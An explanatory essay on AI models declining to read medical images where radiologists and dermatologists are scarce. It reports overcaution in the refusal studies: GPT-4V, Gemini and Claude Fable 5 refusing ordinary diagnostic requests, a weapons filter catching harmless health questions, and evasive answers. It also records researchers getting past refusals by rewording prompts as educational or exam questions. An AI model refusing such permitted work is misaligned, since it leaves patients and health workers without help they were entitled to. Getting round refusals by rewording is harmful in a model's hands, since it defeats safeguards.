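# What patients lose when AI models decline to read medical images where specialists are scarce

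## Who reads medical images where specialists are scarce

General-purpose AI models that accept images can comment on an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of a rash, but some decline to, and some developers' terms forbid this use. What a patient loses when a model declines depends on who else would have given a reading, which states what the image shows and what that probably means. Baseline care is whatever the patient would get without the model's reading. In a well-staffed hospital that is a specialist's report, but across much of Africa and Asia it is more often the opinion of a nurse, a clinical officer or a junior doctor, and sometimes the patient gets no opinion at all.

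On a weekend morning in February 2020, a 39-year-old man with a gunshot or stab wound had a chest X-ray at a district hospital in South Africa. The hospital has more than 300 beds and stores its images digitally, but no radiologist reports them outside working hours. A junior doctor in the emergency centre read the film and did not record the blood that had collected between the man's right lung and his chest wall (haemothorax). Two radiologists who later read the film for research reported it. The researchers classed the finding as subtle and the miss as clinically significant, meaning that it affected his treatment and may have affected his outcome.

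A radiologist, a doctor with years of extra training in interpreting images, would check that the film was good enough to read, examine the lungs, heart, bones and the spaces between them, and write a report for the treating doctor. A dermatologist does similar work on skin, but usually sees the patient in person and can feel a lump, ask how long it has been there, or cut out a sample for the laboratory.

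Liu, O'Hagan and colleagues (2022), in *After-hour trauma-radiograph interpretation in the emergency centre of a District Hospital*, reviewed 140 films from two weekends, the wounded man's among them, and compared the emergency doctors' notes with the radiologists' reports. For the 52 chest films the counts were:

| | Radiologists found an abnormality | Radiologists found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
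| Emergency doctor recorded one | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Emergency doctor recorded none | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 16 | 36 | 52 |

(Liu and colleagues elsewhere count 17 abnormal chest films, but the four cells give 16.)

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader flags, here 6 out of 16, or 38%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a reader clears, here 35 out of 36, or 97%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease, here 16 out of 52, or 31%.

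How far to trust a positive reading depends on prevalence. On those weekends, 6 of the 7 chest films that the doctors flagged were abnormal. If the same doctors, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read 1,000 films at a screening clinic where 5% are abnormal, they would flag about 19 of the 50 abnormal films and about 26 of the 950 normal ones, so most of their positive readings would be false.

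The 38% comes from a harsh scoring method. A film with two injuries apparently counted as a miss if the doctor wrote down only one, and so did an injury that a doctor saw but did not write down. The doctors recorded 14 of the 22 individual soft-tissue injuries in the chest (64%), including all eight collapsed lungs. Across the whole body they missed 31 of 74 injuries, 25 of them clinically significant. They rarely raised false alarms, but one patient got a chest drain for air and blood that were not there.

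### How few specialists there are

The International Atomic Energy Agency's IMAGINE database has the most complete count of radiologists. *Lancet Oncology Commission on Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* (Hricak, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues, 2021) published its first results by country income group. *How Many Radiologists Are There in the World?*, a page from the imaging software company Collective Minds, gives figures for December 2022. The company calculated the figures for the two middle-income groups from each group's share of the world total.

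| Radiologists per million people | Mean across countries (published 2021) | Median country (published 2021) | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 97.9 | 93.1 | 93 |
| Upper-middle-income | 66.8 | 30.6 | about 65 |
| Lower-middle-income | 22.3 | 6.9 | about 15 |
| Low-income | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

The medians describe a typical country better than the means do. In the lower-middle-income group, a few well-supplied countries raise the mean to 22 radiologists per million people, but half the countries have fewer than 7. In the low-income group, 794 radiologists serve 697 million people, or about one for every 880,000. The United Kingdom has 103 per million, including trainees, yet it is struggling to keep pace with demand, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*.

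National averages also overstate radiologist staffing in the public hospitals that most people use. Botswana has 6.4 radiologists per million people, which is high for the region, but *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* found that only 4 of the country's 15 radiologists work in the public sector.

Ghana has about 3 radiologists per million people. More than half of them work in the capital region, and several regions have none. Dermatologists are even scarcer. *Dermatology in Ghana* (2017) put the number of certified dermatologists at fewer than 25 for about 25 million people, or roughly one per million. The country's only dermatology training fellowship had opened in 2012, at a hospital in Accra whose skin clinic ran twice a week and saw about 50 patients. The fellowship has presumably added to the number of dermatologists since then. Demand for skin care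 is large, with *Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice of Primary Care Physicians Toward Common Skin Diseases* attributing between 6% and 24% of primary care visits in Africa to skin conditions.

Projections suggest that training more specialists will not close the gap soon. *Cancer workforce*, a second Lancet Oncology commission by Hricak, Ward and colleagues, published in June 2026, modelled 17 common cancers and 18 kinds of health worker and projected a worldwide shortage of about 100 million workers in 2050. Radiology Business' *‘Cancer crisis’* reports that about 725,000 of these are radiologists, including 389,000 in Asia, 275,000 in Africa and about 2,000 in North America. The projected shortage of radiologists is about twice the 2022 workforce of roughly 345,000. The estimate is modelled from the needs of cancer patients, so it leaves out the broken bones and infected lungs that make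 up much of a district hospital's X-ray work.

### What happens to the images now

X-ray machines have spread much further than the people who can report on the images. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues, 2026) cites a national audit of Ghanaian X-ray facilities in which 53.8% had no radiologist on site and 19.7% had one full time. Over half of the facilities told the auditors that all of their radiographs went unreported. Many of the facilities take more than 10,000 radiographs a year.

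Where a radiologist was available, emergency cases usually got a report within 24 hours, and other patients often waited two or three days. Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues quote a benchmark of 4 hours for urgent cases and 24 hours for the rest. They also cite delays of up to ten days in South Africa, where most radiographs never get a report. Rich countries miss the benchmark too. Emergency departments in Australia can wait more than 4 hours, although the report does eventually arrive.

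An image is "unreported" when no specialist has written a formal report on it, though a non-specialist reader has usually looked at it. Here, a non-specialist reader means a nurse, clinical officer, general doctor or radiographer (the person who takes the image) who reads images without specialist training. In Ghana, workplace rules allow radiographers to help informally but not to issue a diagnostic report, so the doctor who requested the film is responsible for interpreting it.

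Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues interviewed eight such doctors in 2023. Several said they asked a senior colleague when they were unsure. One did not know whether to request a report or wait for one. Another had learned to read X-rays in a one-semester course, mostly on chest films, and another said, "Once you don't know, you resort to guesswork." Eight interviews cannot show how common any of this is, but they do show differences that the audit's percentages don't record, such as whether two doctors looked carefully at an unreported film or one looked hurriedly and guessed.

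### How accurate non-specialist readers are

Acquah, Anyitey-Kokor and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy Of Junior Doctor Plain Trauma X-Ray Interpretation*, pooled seven studies of junior emergency doctors reading trauma films. The pooled sensitivity was 65%, which means these doctors missed about one abnormal film in three, and specificity was 89%. The plausible range for sensitivity was 47% to 80%, because results varied considerably between studies, partly depending on which part of the body the doctors were reading.

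*Towards task shifting?* (du Plessis and Pitcher, 2015) compared eight junior doctors with nine experienced radiographers at a South African hospital. Each reader saw the same 40 limb X-rays and had 30 seconds per film to say whether there was a fracture. The doctors were right 67.8% of the time and the radiographers 81.5%. The radiographers did better only because they caught more of the fractures, 86% against the doctors' 69%. Both groups wrongly called a fracture on about a third of the normal films.

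So the staff who take the images read them better than the doctors, although in South Africa the doctors have authority to report them and these staff don't. Neither group came near the 95% accuracy that du Plessis and Pitcher regard as necessary for clinical practice. But the test was artificial. The thirty-second limit was short, the readers knew nothing about the patient beyond a recent injury, and only ten of the films were normal. In the district hospital that Liu and colleagues studied, doctors with real patients had a sensitivity of only 42% on limb films but a specificity of 98%. Readers probably look harder for abnormalities in a test than during a weekend shift.

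Tuberculosis is harder to identify on an X-ray than trauma, because it looks like other lung diseases. In Zambia, clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, read most chest X-rays. *Chest radiograph reading and recording system* (Henostroza, Harris and colleagues, 2016) tested two clinical officers and two medical officers (general doctors) on X-rays from 571 prison inmates, and checked their readings against sputum cultures for inmates who had a valid culture result. Sensitivity for tuberculosis ranged from 50% to 68%. Specificity was about 60% for the medical officers, who had taken a five-day course in a standard reading method, and about 40% for the clinical officers, who had received a shorter orientation.

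A reading like this can be of little use. Among inmates without HIV, one clinical officer saw signs of tuberculosis in 68% of those who had the disease and in 62% of those who did not, so inmates with a positive reading were barely more likely to be ill than those with a negative one.

Two features of the design make the readers look worse than they would in ordinary work. The researchers included every film that the screening programme's clinical officer had called abnormal, but only 160 of the 2,746 normal films from inmates without a tuberculosis diagnosis. Most of the healthy people in the sample therefore had films that the officer had already misread as abnormal. Sputum culture also detects some tuberculosis that leaves no visible mark on an X-ray, so no reader could have found those cases.

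Training makes a difference in reading chest films. In a ten-case test in *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation*, general practitioners got 59.0% of the cases right and trainee radiologists 90.5%. Clinical history also helps. At a Ghanaian teaching hospital, according to *Competency in Chest Radiography Interpretation by Junior Doctors*, correct readings of pneumonia rose from 64.7% to 92.9% when junior doctors and final-year students had the patient's history. A doctor at the bedside has that history, which is one reason to be careful with tests that give doctors or AI models only the image.

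All these scores are measured against a reference, usually a radiologist's report, and radiologists disagree with each other. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues, 2026) compared three readings of 240 chest films from a Kenyan hospital. One came from an American radiologist, one from a Kenyan radiologist and one from two lung physicians working together. Agreement on whether a film was normal was 88%, with a kappa of 0.59. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) Kappa was only 0.31 for lung cavities, a classic sign of tuberculosis, and 0.16 for enlarged lymph nodes. A junior doctor who disagrees with the radiologist about a lymph node may well be right. The misses in the South African trauma study are harder to excuse, because its two radiologists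 agreed on 97% of films before any discussion.

The evidence on skin disease is thinner, and much of it comes from health workers who had some help. *The NLR SkinApp* describes a test in Ethiopia and Tanzania of a phone app that helps frontline workers diagnose skin disease. Workers using the app correctly diagnosed 45% of 443 patients, judged against two dermatologists or doctors with equivalent expertise. Sensitivity was 77% for eczema and 23% for HIV-related skin conditions. Workers without the app would presumably have done no better.

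In another pilot, reported in *An mHealth App (eSkinHealth) for Detecting and Managing Skin Diseases*, nurses reached 62% on neglected tropical skin diseases, a group that includes leprosy, scabies and Buruli ulcer. They did best on yaws, for which they had a rapid test kit. The World Health Organization also publishes flow charts that start from one of four visible signs (a lump, an ulcer, a swollen limb or a patch) and lead to a likely diagnosis or a referral. *The Skin* reports that primary care workers in Mali were still diagnosing more accurately 12 to 18 months after a short training course.

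These readers are the relevant comparison for a general model in most district hospitals and rural clinics. A model that performs much worse than a radiologist could be better or worse than a reader who misses a third of injuries, and only a direct comparison can show which.

### Sending the image to a specialist elsewhere

Teleradiology and teledermatology let patients consult a specialist without travelling. Most services in poor settings use "store-and-forward", in which the local worker sends a case and the specialist answers when free, so they don't need to be online at the same time.

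*Pediatric Teleradiology in Low-Income Settings and the Areas for Future Research*, by a radiologist who volunteers for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), describes how hospitals that still develop X-rays on film get them read remotely. A worker puts the film on a light box, photographs it with a digital camera and uploads the picture to a web platform. The case waits there until a radiologist, often an unpaid volunteer, opens it and sends back an opinion. Sites with digital X-ray machines skip the camera and send the original file. For skin conditions, the image is a photograph of the patient.

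Photographing a film loses some detail, but usually not enough to make it unreadable. Navuluri and colleagues photographed 243 Kenyan films with an ordinary 8-megapixel tablet, and every reader could interpret 240 of them. The quality of the original X-ray is a bigger worry, since the films the MSF volunteer received ranged from very poor to fully diagnostic.

Remote readers can answer quickly. In *Teleradiology Usage and User Satisfaction with the Telemedicine System*, a review of the first four years of MSF's service from April 2010, the median response time was 6.1 hours, and three-quarters of answers arrived within 20 hours. By comparison, non-emergency patients in Ghanaian hospitals with a radiologist often wait two or three days. Remote reports can also change patients' care. *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa* cites a service in Malawi where they changed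 the management of 36 patients, or 23.5%.

This approach fails at high volume. MSF's platform handled 564 radiology cases from 22 countries in those four years. The Kenyan hospital in Navuluri and colleagues' study takes about 36,000 chest X-rays a year, so MSF's four-year total is less than a week of that hospital's chest X-rays. A larger project in Angola produced 20,564 digital X-rays without on-site supervision, which suggests that the technology can scale, but the cost of the equipment was the barrier.

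Poor connectivity is a smaller problem for plain X-rays than for scans with hundreds of slices, since the median file on MSF's platform was under one megabyte. Unreliable electricity can be a larger problem than connectivity, and Hricak and colleagues' 2021 commission describes power cuts and surges as common in many of the places that need imaging most.

The harder limit is the number of specialists. Four of the 14 radiologists on MSF's panel reported 90% of the cases. In the Ghanaian audit, 16.2% of facilities relied on remote reporting. If the radiologists at the other end are also in Ghana, reading films for a distant district takes time from the queue in their own hospital. Volunteers abroad add capacity, but only in the hours they can spare. The same limit applies to dermatology. *Teledermatology in Low-Resource Settings* (Delaigue, Morand and colleagues, 2014) reports that it was the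 second most requested specialty on MSF's platform.

### From a reader within hours to nobody

Baseline care can therefore differ widely between two patients with the same image. It can differ even within one hospital, as it did for the wounded man in South Africa, whose X-ray came when no radiologist was reporting. A patient at an MSF site with a working connection may have a specialist's opinion by evening. Some clinics have software that detects a single disease, such as tuberculosis, which also changes the baseline.

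In other places, patients wait for a reading. One of the doctors in Ghana said that junior colleagues in underserved areas hold off on major decisions until a qualified person reports on the image. Their patients start treatment late, even if the report is excellent.

In some places there may be no doctor even to guess at what an image shows. Du Plessis and Pitcher write that a shortage of general doctors leaves most acute trauma films in sub-Saharan Africa unreported, particularly in rural areas. For skin conditions, the eSkinHealth pilot provides a rare count of the diagnoses patients get without special help. Its comparison group, which did not have the app, registered 294 cases of skin conditions other than neglected tropical diseases. In 100 of them, the only recorded diagnosis was "dermatosis", which means skin disease.

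## How general models withhold a reading, and how often

A health worker who can't describe a rash more specifically than "dermatosis" can photograph it and show it to a general AI model. Most of these models now answer. A model withholds a reading when someone asks for one and does not get it. Withholding takes several forms, some much easier for the user to get around than others.

### Forms of withholding

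The most direct way for a model to withhold a reading is to refuse explicitly. Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first ChatGPT model that accepted images. For some images, it replied that it was "unable to provide diagnoses or interpret medical images".

A filter is separate software that checks the request or the answer and can block it, leaving the user with a content-policy message or an empty reply. Filters can block images for reasons unrelated to medicine. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a test on Japanese medical licensing exams, Grok-4 refused six images because they showed identifiable body parts, such as faces or genitals. It answered once the researchers explained that the question came from an exam. A patient with a genital ulcer can't honestly give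 that explanation. This kind of filter probably matters more for skin photographs, which can show these body parts, than for X-rays.

A developer's terms of use can forbid a request that the model would otherwise answer. For example, OpenAI forbids customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, to analyse medical images. Such a ban only affects people who read and follow the terms.

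A model can also reply at length without giving a reading. It might describe a white area at the base of the right lung but never mention pneumonia, or name a category too broad to be useful. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) gave no credit for answers like "vasculopathy", which only means a disease of the blood vessels.

The last form of withholding is a referral to a specialist the user cannot reach. "Please ask a radiologist to look at this film" is good advice in Accra, but in a Ghanaian district with no radiologist, it leaves the doctor to treat the patient as they would have without the model, which may mean guessing.

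A disclaimer differs from a refusal because it comes with a full answer. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, one typical disclaimer read "This X-Ray must be reviewed by your child's medical team". A parent who sees that sentence under a reading still has the reading, whereas the sentence alone would only refer them to the medical team.

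Some failures to answer are technical. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models returned a diagnosis in about 65% of hospital cases, compared with more than 99% for Google's models. The main reason was that Anthropic accepted at most 100 images per request at the time, and a CT or MRI scan can contain hundreds. Anthropic has since raised the limit to 600 for most of its models, but its chat website still takes only 20 images per message. These limits don't affect requests with a single image, such as a chest film or a photograph of a rash.

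### Early image models refused often

Between October 2023 and January 2024, Huppertz and colleagues submitted 206 X-rays, scans and angiograms (images of blood vessels) from a German university hospital to GPT-4V through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They submitted each image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. GPT-4V at first refused to read 89 images (43%) when they were submitted alone and 27 (13%) when the patient's details were included. It refused X-rays more often than CT or MRI scans.

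These refusals were easy to overcome. The researchers repeated the question and asked the model to answer it. If it refused again, they added that the question was for education, and they eventually got a diagnosis for every image. It is doubtful that a patient would have benefited, since GPT-4V named the right disease for only 17 of the 206 images it was given without clinical details.

Brin and colleagues got far fewer refusals from the same model. It gave no answer about disease for 14 of 230 emergency images (6%), and some of those replies were just the word "unknown", which may have meant uncertainty rather than refusal. They sent the images through the API, the interface that software developers use, and began their prompt by saying that they were studying the model's abilities in healthcare. So how a person reaches a model and phrases the request can change the refusal rate a lot.

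By 2025, companies' models differed widely in how often they declined to read medical images. *An Exploratory Study* (Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots through their public websites in the first ten days of May 2025, giving each 16 images of kidneys, bladders and other urological subjects. Google's Gemini 1.5 declined all 16, Microsoft's Copilot declined four (three of them ultrasound images), and ChatGPT-4o and Grok 2 declined none. Every refusal was a content-policy message, so the test did not measure whether Gemini could read the images.

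Sixteen images is a very small sample. A model that declines one image in ten would still answer all 16 about one time in five, so the fact that ChatGPT and Grok answered every image is only weak evidence that they don't decline. Gemini's 16 refusals are much harder to explain by chance.

But those results may reflect Google's website more than the model behind it. A few weeks earlier, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, had sent mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to several models through their APIs, including Gemini 1.5, which apparently gave readings they could check for accuracy. If so, a developer could get a reading from Gemini while a patient using the website could not.

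### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 6,845 questions from eight standard test sets and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The tests ran through the API after Anthropic restored public access to it on July 1.

| Test set | Content | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
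|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Rare diseases, from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Pathology images, mostly tissue under a microscope | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Summaries of medical research | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
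| SLAKE | X-rays and scans | 250 | none |
| VQA-RAD | X-rays and scans | 179 | none |

Okonkwo and colleagues write that Fable 5 refused questions in five of the eight sets, but their figures show refusals in six. The counts for those six add up to the paper's total of 1,945, so Fable 5 refused none of the 429 radiology questions. But those questions require only a word or short phrase about an image, which is a smaller task than diagnosing a patient. The older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused very little, except that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% of SLAKE. Fable 5 was at least as accurate as these models on the questions it answered.

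Rewording the request barely helped. When the researchers resubmitted the 1,115 refused RareBench cases in more neutral language, without telling the model that it was assisting a specialist, Fable 5 still refused 91% of them. GPT-4V had always answered after rewording. A filter blocking Fable 5's answers would explain the difference.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish why Fable 5 refused. One possible cause is the filter that Anthropic added to stop people from using the model to make biological or chemical weapons. The filter is meant to catch requests such as how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus, but the refused questions were mostly about ordinary medicine. If it reacts to biological subject matter in general, that might explain why Fable 5 refused questions about tissue slides so much more often than questions about X-rays. But the researchers found no pattern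 to which pathology questions it refused.

There is also evidence that the filter didn't cause these refusals. According to Anthropic's release documents, a request that triggers the filter goes to Opus 4.8, which then answers. In all 1,945 refusals, the API listed Fable 5 as the model that handled the request. Rerouting may not have operated for requests like these, but an outside test can't determine whether it did.

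The filter affected ordinary health questions. From June 9 to 12, 2026, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 common health searches into Fable 5's website, with no images. The website sent 243 of them (49%) to Opus 4.8. Another 21 answers stopped partway, which may be worse than a refusal because the reader can miss out on the warning that usually comes at the end.

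Disease words seemed to matter more than the purpose of the question. The website rerouted 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer", but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It sent "How common is breast cancer in men?" to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 answered "How can you tell if a breast lump is cancerous?" Most requests for a reading resemble the second question. Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether Opus 4.8 then answered, so the 49% is not a refusal rate.

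They also cite a later post in which Anthropic says it set the filter to block some requests it knew were likely to be harmless, and left a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This makes the filter a more plausible explanation for the July refusals, but it is still unproven.

### How often models withhold now

For X-rays and scans, most general models now answer. In the 2026 tests that counted refusals, the rates ran from zero to about 7%.

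In the largest test, run in March 2026, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues sent 705 dental X-rays to each of three models 12 times to see whether the patient's stated race or sex changed the advice (*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, 2026). GPT-5.4 refused 227 of its 8,460 requests (2.7%). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same number and refused none.

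Even that small figure may overstate refusal. The researchers counted a refusal whenever a model marked a case "unable to determine". A model might do that because the film is unclear, which is abstention (declining a particular case because of uncertainty about it) rather than refusal. The researchers also submitted each film 12 times, so all 227 responses could come from as few as 19 films.

Gemini 2.5 Flash never refused a dental X-ray in that study, but the prompt told it to act as an experienced oral surgeon, which patients' prompts don't usually do. When Adiniaev and colleagues typed in health searches without any such role, the same model declined 19% of them.

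A newer test comes closer to ordinary use because it reached the chatbots through their public websites. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, 32 difficult cases, all but one with an image and most with X-rays. In the 177 of 224 attempts that failed, no chatbot declined, asked for a better image or said it was unsure. A refusal would almost certainly have counted as a failure, so the chatbots apparently answered almost every time, apart from a few technical failures by one of them. The failure rate is a poor guide to everyday accuracy because the cases were chosen to be hard, but the test is fairly convincing evidence that these chatbots now rarely refuse to read X-rays.

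There is less evidence on skin photographs. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to three likely diagnoses per case, based on photographs the patients had taken. They do not mention refusals, which were probably rare, since frequent refusals would have left obvious gaps in the results. But Dolphin and Knowles prompted the models to act as dermatologists, and nobody seems to have counted how often current models decline to read a layperson's photograph of a face or a genital sore.

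The user's language may also matter. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so this gap may be closing. All the questions were text, and results could differ for photographs.

These counts leave out evasive answers. *HealMed*, for example, counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. A description without a diagnosis, or general advice that ends with a referral, would count as an answer. IatroBench, a test with written medical questions, found that models tell laypeople less than they tell doctors, so refusal rates may understate how much a nurse or a patient loses to evasive answers.

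The newest models in these tests already have successors. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, which could decline medical images more or less often than Fable 5. Gemini went from declining every image in one test to declining almost none in others within about a year, although the tests and versions differed.

### Disclaimers have become rarer too

Between February and April 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models released from 2023 to 2025 on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. They sent each image three times, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it gave the model's own limits, for example that it was an AI or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

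"A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models" reports that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's results for the four individual models, which have a simple average of about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of its answers about the other two types of image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them only to 3% of its answers about skin images, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none. Google was therefore the only one of the four companies whose 2025 model still often added disclaimers.

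Disclaimer rates vary widely between studies. In the study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 97% of its answers, while the versions of GPT-4o that Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested added one to at most about 12% of mammogram answers. The hip study apparently also counted reminders that an AI reading should not replace an expert's, which may explain part of the gap. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a test on low back pain, disclaimers appeared in 83% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

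That last pattern is presumably the opposite of what a cautious developer would want, since an image question is closer to a request for a diagnosis. Even so, when a model omits the disclaimer, the patient loses a warning but still gets the reading that a refusal would withhold.

### What developers' terms forbid, and why

Written policy is stricter than the models' behaviour. The November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyze medical images". The ban also covers heart tracings and genetic sequences, with no exception for places without a radiologist.

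Ordinary ChatGPT has no ban that specific. OpenAI states in a general clause that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness, and it makes users responsible for following the law. A hospital that pays for the medical version is therefore not allowed to use it to read an X-ray, even though ordinary ChatGPT answered nearly all of the X-ray cases in *ClinEdge*.

Anthropic is more permissive. *Vision*, its current guide to using Claude with images, says that Claude can analyse general medical images but is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CT or MRI. It doesn't say which group X-rays fall into or mention skin photographs. It adds that Claude's answers are no substitute for professional advice and that sensitive image analysis needs human oversight. A nurse who asks about a rash and then examines the patient seems to be within those limits.

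Anthropic has also published principles that weigh against refusing too readily. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, the company says that failing to help has real downsides, though it is sometimes justified. Anthropic accepts those downsides with Fable 5's filter in order to make biological weapons harder to build. Google's 2025 terms for developers using the Gemini API were closer to OpenAI's and barred use in clinical practice.

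Device law is probably the main reason for OpenAI's ban. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption doesn't cover software intended to analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. OpenAI gives no reason for the ban in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but the ban lists the same three kinds of input in almost the same words.

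A company that sells a device for reading medical images usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and has to show that the product is safe and effective for a stated use. This is difficult for a general model because people can ask it about any part of the body and its developer may replace it within months.

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends, which regulators judge partly from what the company says about it. Terms stating that a chatbot is not for diagnosis therefore help the company argue that it is not selling a device. That argument is harder to make for a product with "Healthcare" in its name, which may be why OpenAI wrote an explicit ban for that one. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is also a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, and the maker's labels, instructions and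 advertising help establish that intention.

These laws protect patients from untested products and were written for countries where the usual alternative is a specialist's report. OpenAI's ban applies everywhere, so it also binds a hospital in Ghana that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare. A clinical officer with a phone and a free account has probably never read the terms and will usually get an answer. But a health ministry or charity that wants to offer readings to a hundred clinics would have its lawyers read the terms first.

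## When not helping counts as harm

A health ministry that takes its lawyers' advice and drops a plan to use AI to read medical images leaves its clinics as they were. One could say this harms nobody, since no patient ends up worse off than before. One could also say it harms every patient who dies of something a model would have spotted, if the comparison is with what would have happened had the ministry gone ahead.

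Most philosophical work on harm starts from the second comparison. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends the standard version, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had it not happened.

Suppose a clinical officer photographs the chest film of a woman with a fever and asks a general model what it shows. The model declines. The officer sees nothing wrong and sends her home, and a week later she is in hospital with severe pneumonia. The refusal harmed her, on this account, if all of the following are true:

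1. If the model had not declined, it would have given a reading.
2. The reading would have mentioned the pneumonia.
3. The officer would have believed it and given her antibiotics, and the clinic had some in stock.
4. With the antibiotics she would have been better off, on the whole, than she is now.

The first premise is less certain than it looks. "If the model had not declined" refers to the most similar situation in which the model doesn't refuse, and she might not have got a reading then either. Hanna makes this point with Batman, who considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, Batman might never have made up his mind, and Robin would still not have the Batmobile. Similarly, a model that didn't refuse might have given an evasive answer instead.

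The other premises are factual claims about the model, the officer and the clinic. If the model would have classified the film as normal, the refusal made no difference to the patient. If it would have wrongly identified a collapsed lung, and the officer would have put in a chest drain, the refusal benefited her.

### Failing to help someone who has no claim to help

The philosopher Ben Bradley rejects the account, objecting that it turns ordinary failures to be generous into harms. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman only failed to do him a favour. A developer could similarly argue that it never promised anyone an X-ray reading, so a patient who doesn't get one has only missed a favour.

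Duncan Purves, in *Harming as making worse off*, tries to fix the account by counting an event as a harm only if it makes a person's life go as it does, rather than merely allowing it to. A refusal presumably only allows the pneumonia to run its course, so refusals would almost never be harms. But suppose the model names the pneumonia and misses some fluid beside the lung, when it would otherwise have named both. The partial reading leads to treatment and so makes the woman recover, though more slowly than she would have after a full reading. Oddly, the partial reading then seems to harm her on Purves's definition, while a refusal that left her in hospital would not.

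In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), Neil Feit accepts the conclusion that Bradley finds absurd and argues that the disputed cases are harms, of a kind he calls preventive. Hanna agrees about some of them. A thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient harms the patient, even though the thief only stops a benefit from arriving. The Joker also stops a benefit from arriving, by changing Batman's mind. Hanna argues that if the Joker's persuasion harms Robin, Batman's change of mind does too, because it has the same effect on Robin.

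Hanna thinks the harm to Robin is small and gives Batman little reason to hand over the clubs. On this view, people resist calling it a harm because they tend to save the word for acts they think are wrong. Whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it is a separate question.

Another philosopher, Justin Klocksiem, whom Hanna discusses, distinguishes harming from failing to benefit by how close the better outcome was. People tend to see a harm when an intervention stopped someone from being better off, and a failure to benefit when it would have taken an intervention to make them better off. This distinction fits AI models fairly well. A company that never taught its model to read X-rays has failed to benefit patients, while a company that adds a filter to block readings its model can give is closer to the thief. That comparison concerns only the effect on the patient, since the company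 may have had a good reason for the filter.

### When someone else would have made the same mistake

Now suppose the model wrongly calls the woman's film normal. Had it declined, the clinical officer would have read the film and made the same mistake. The woman is no worse off than she would have been, so the account implies that the wrong reading did not harm her. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

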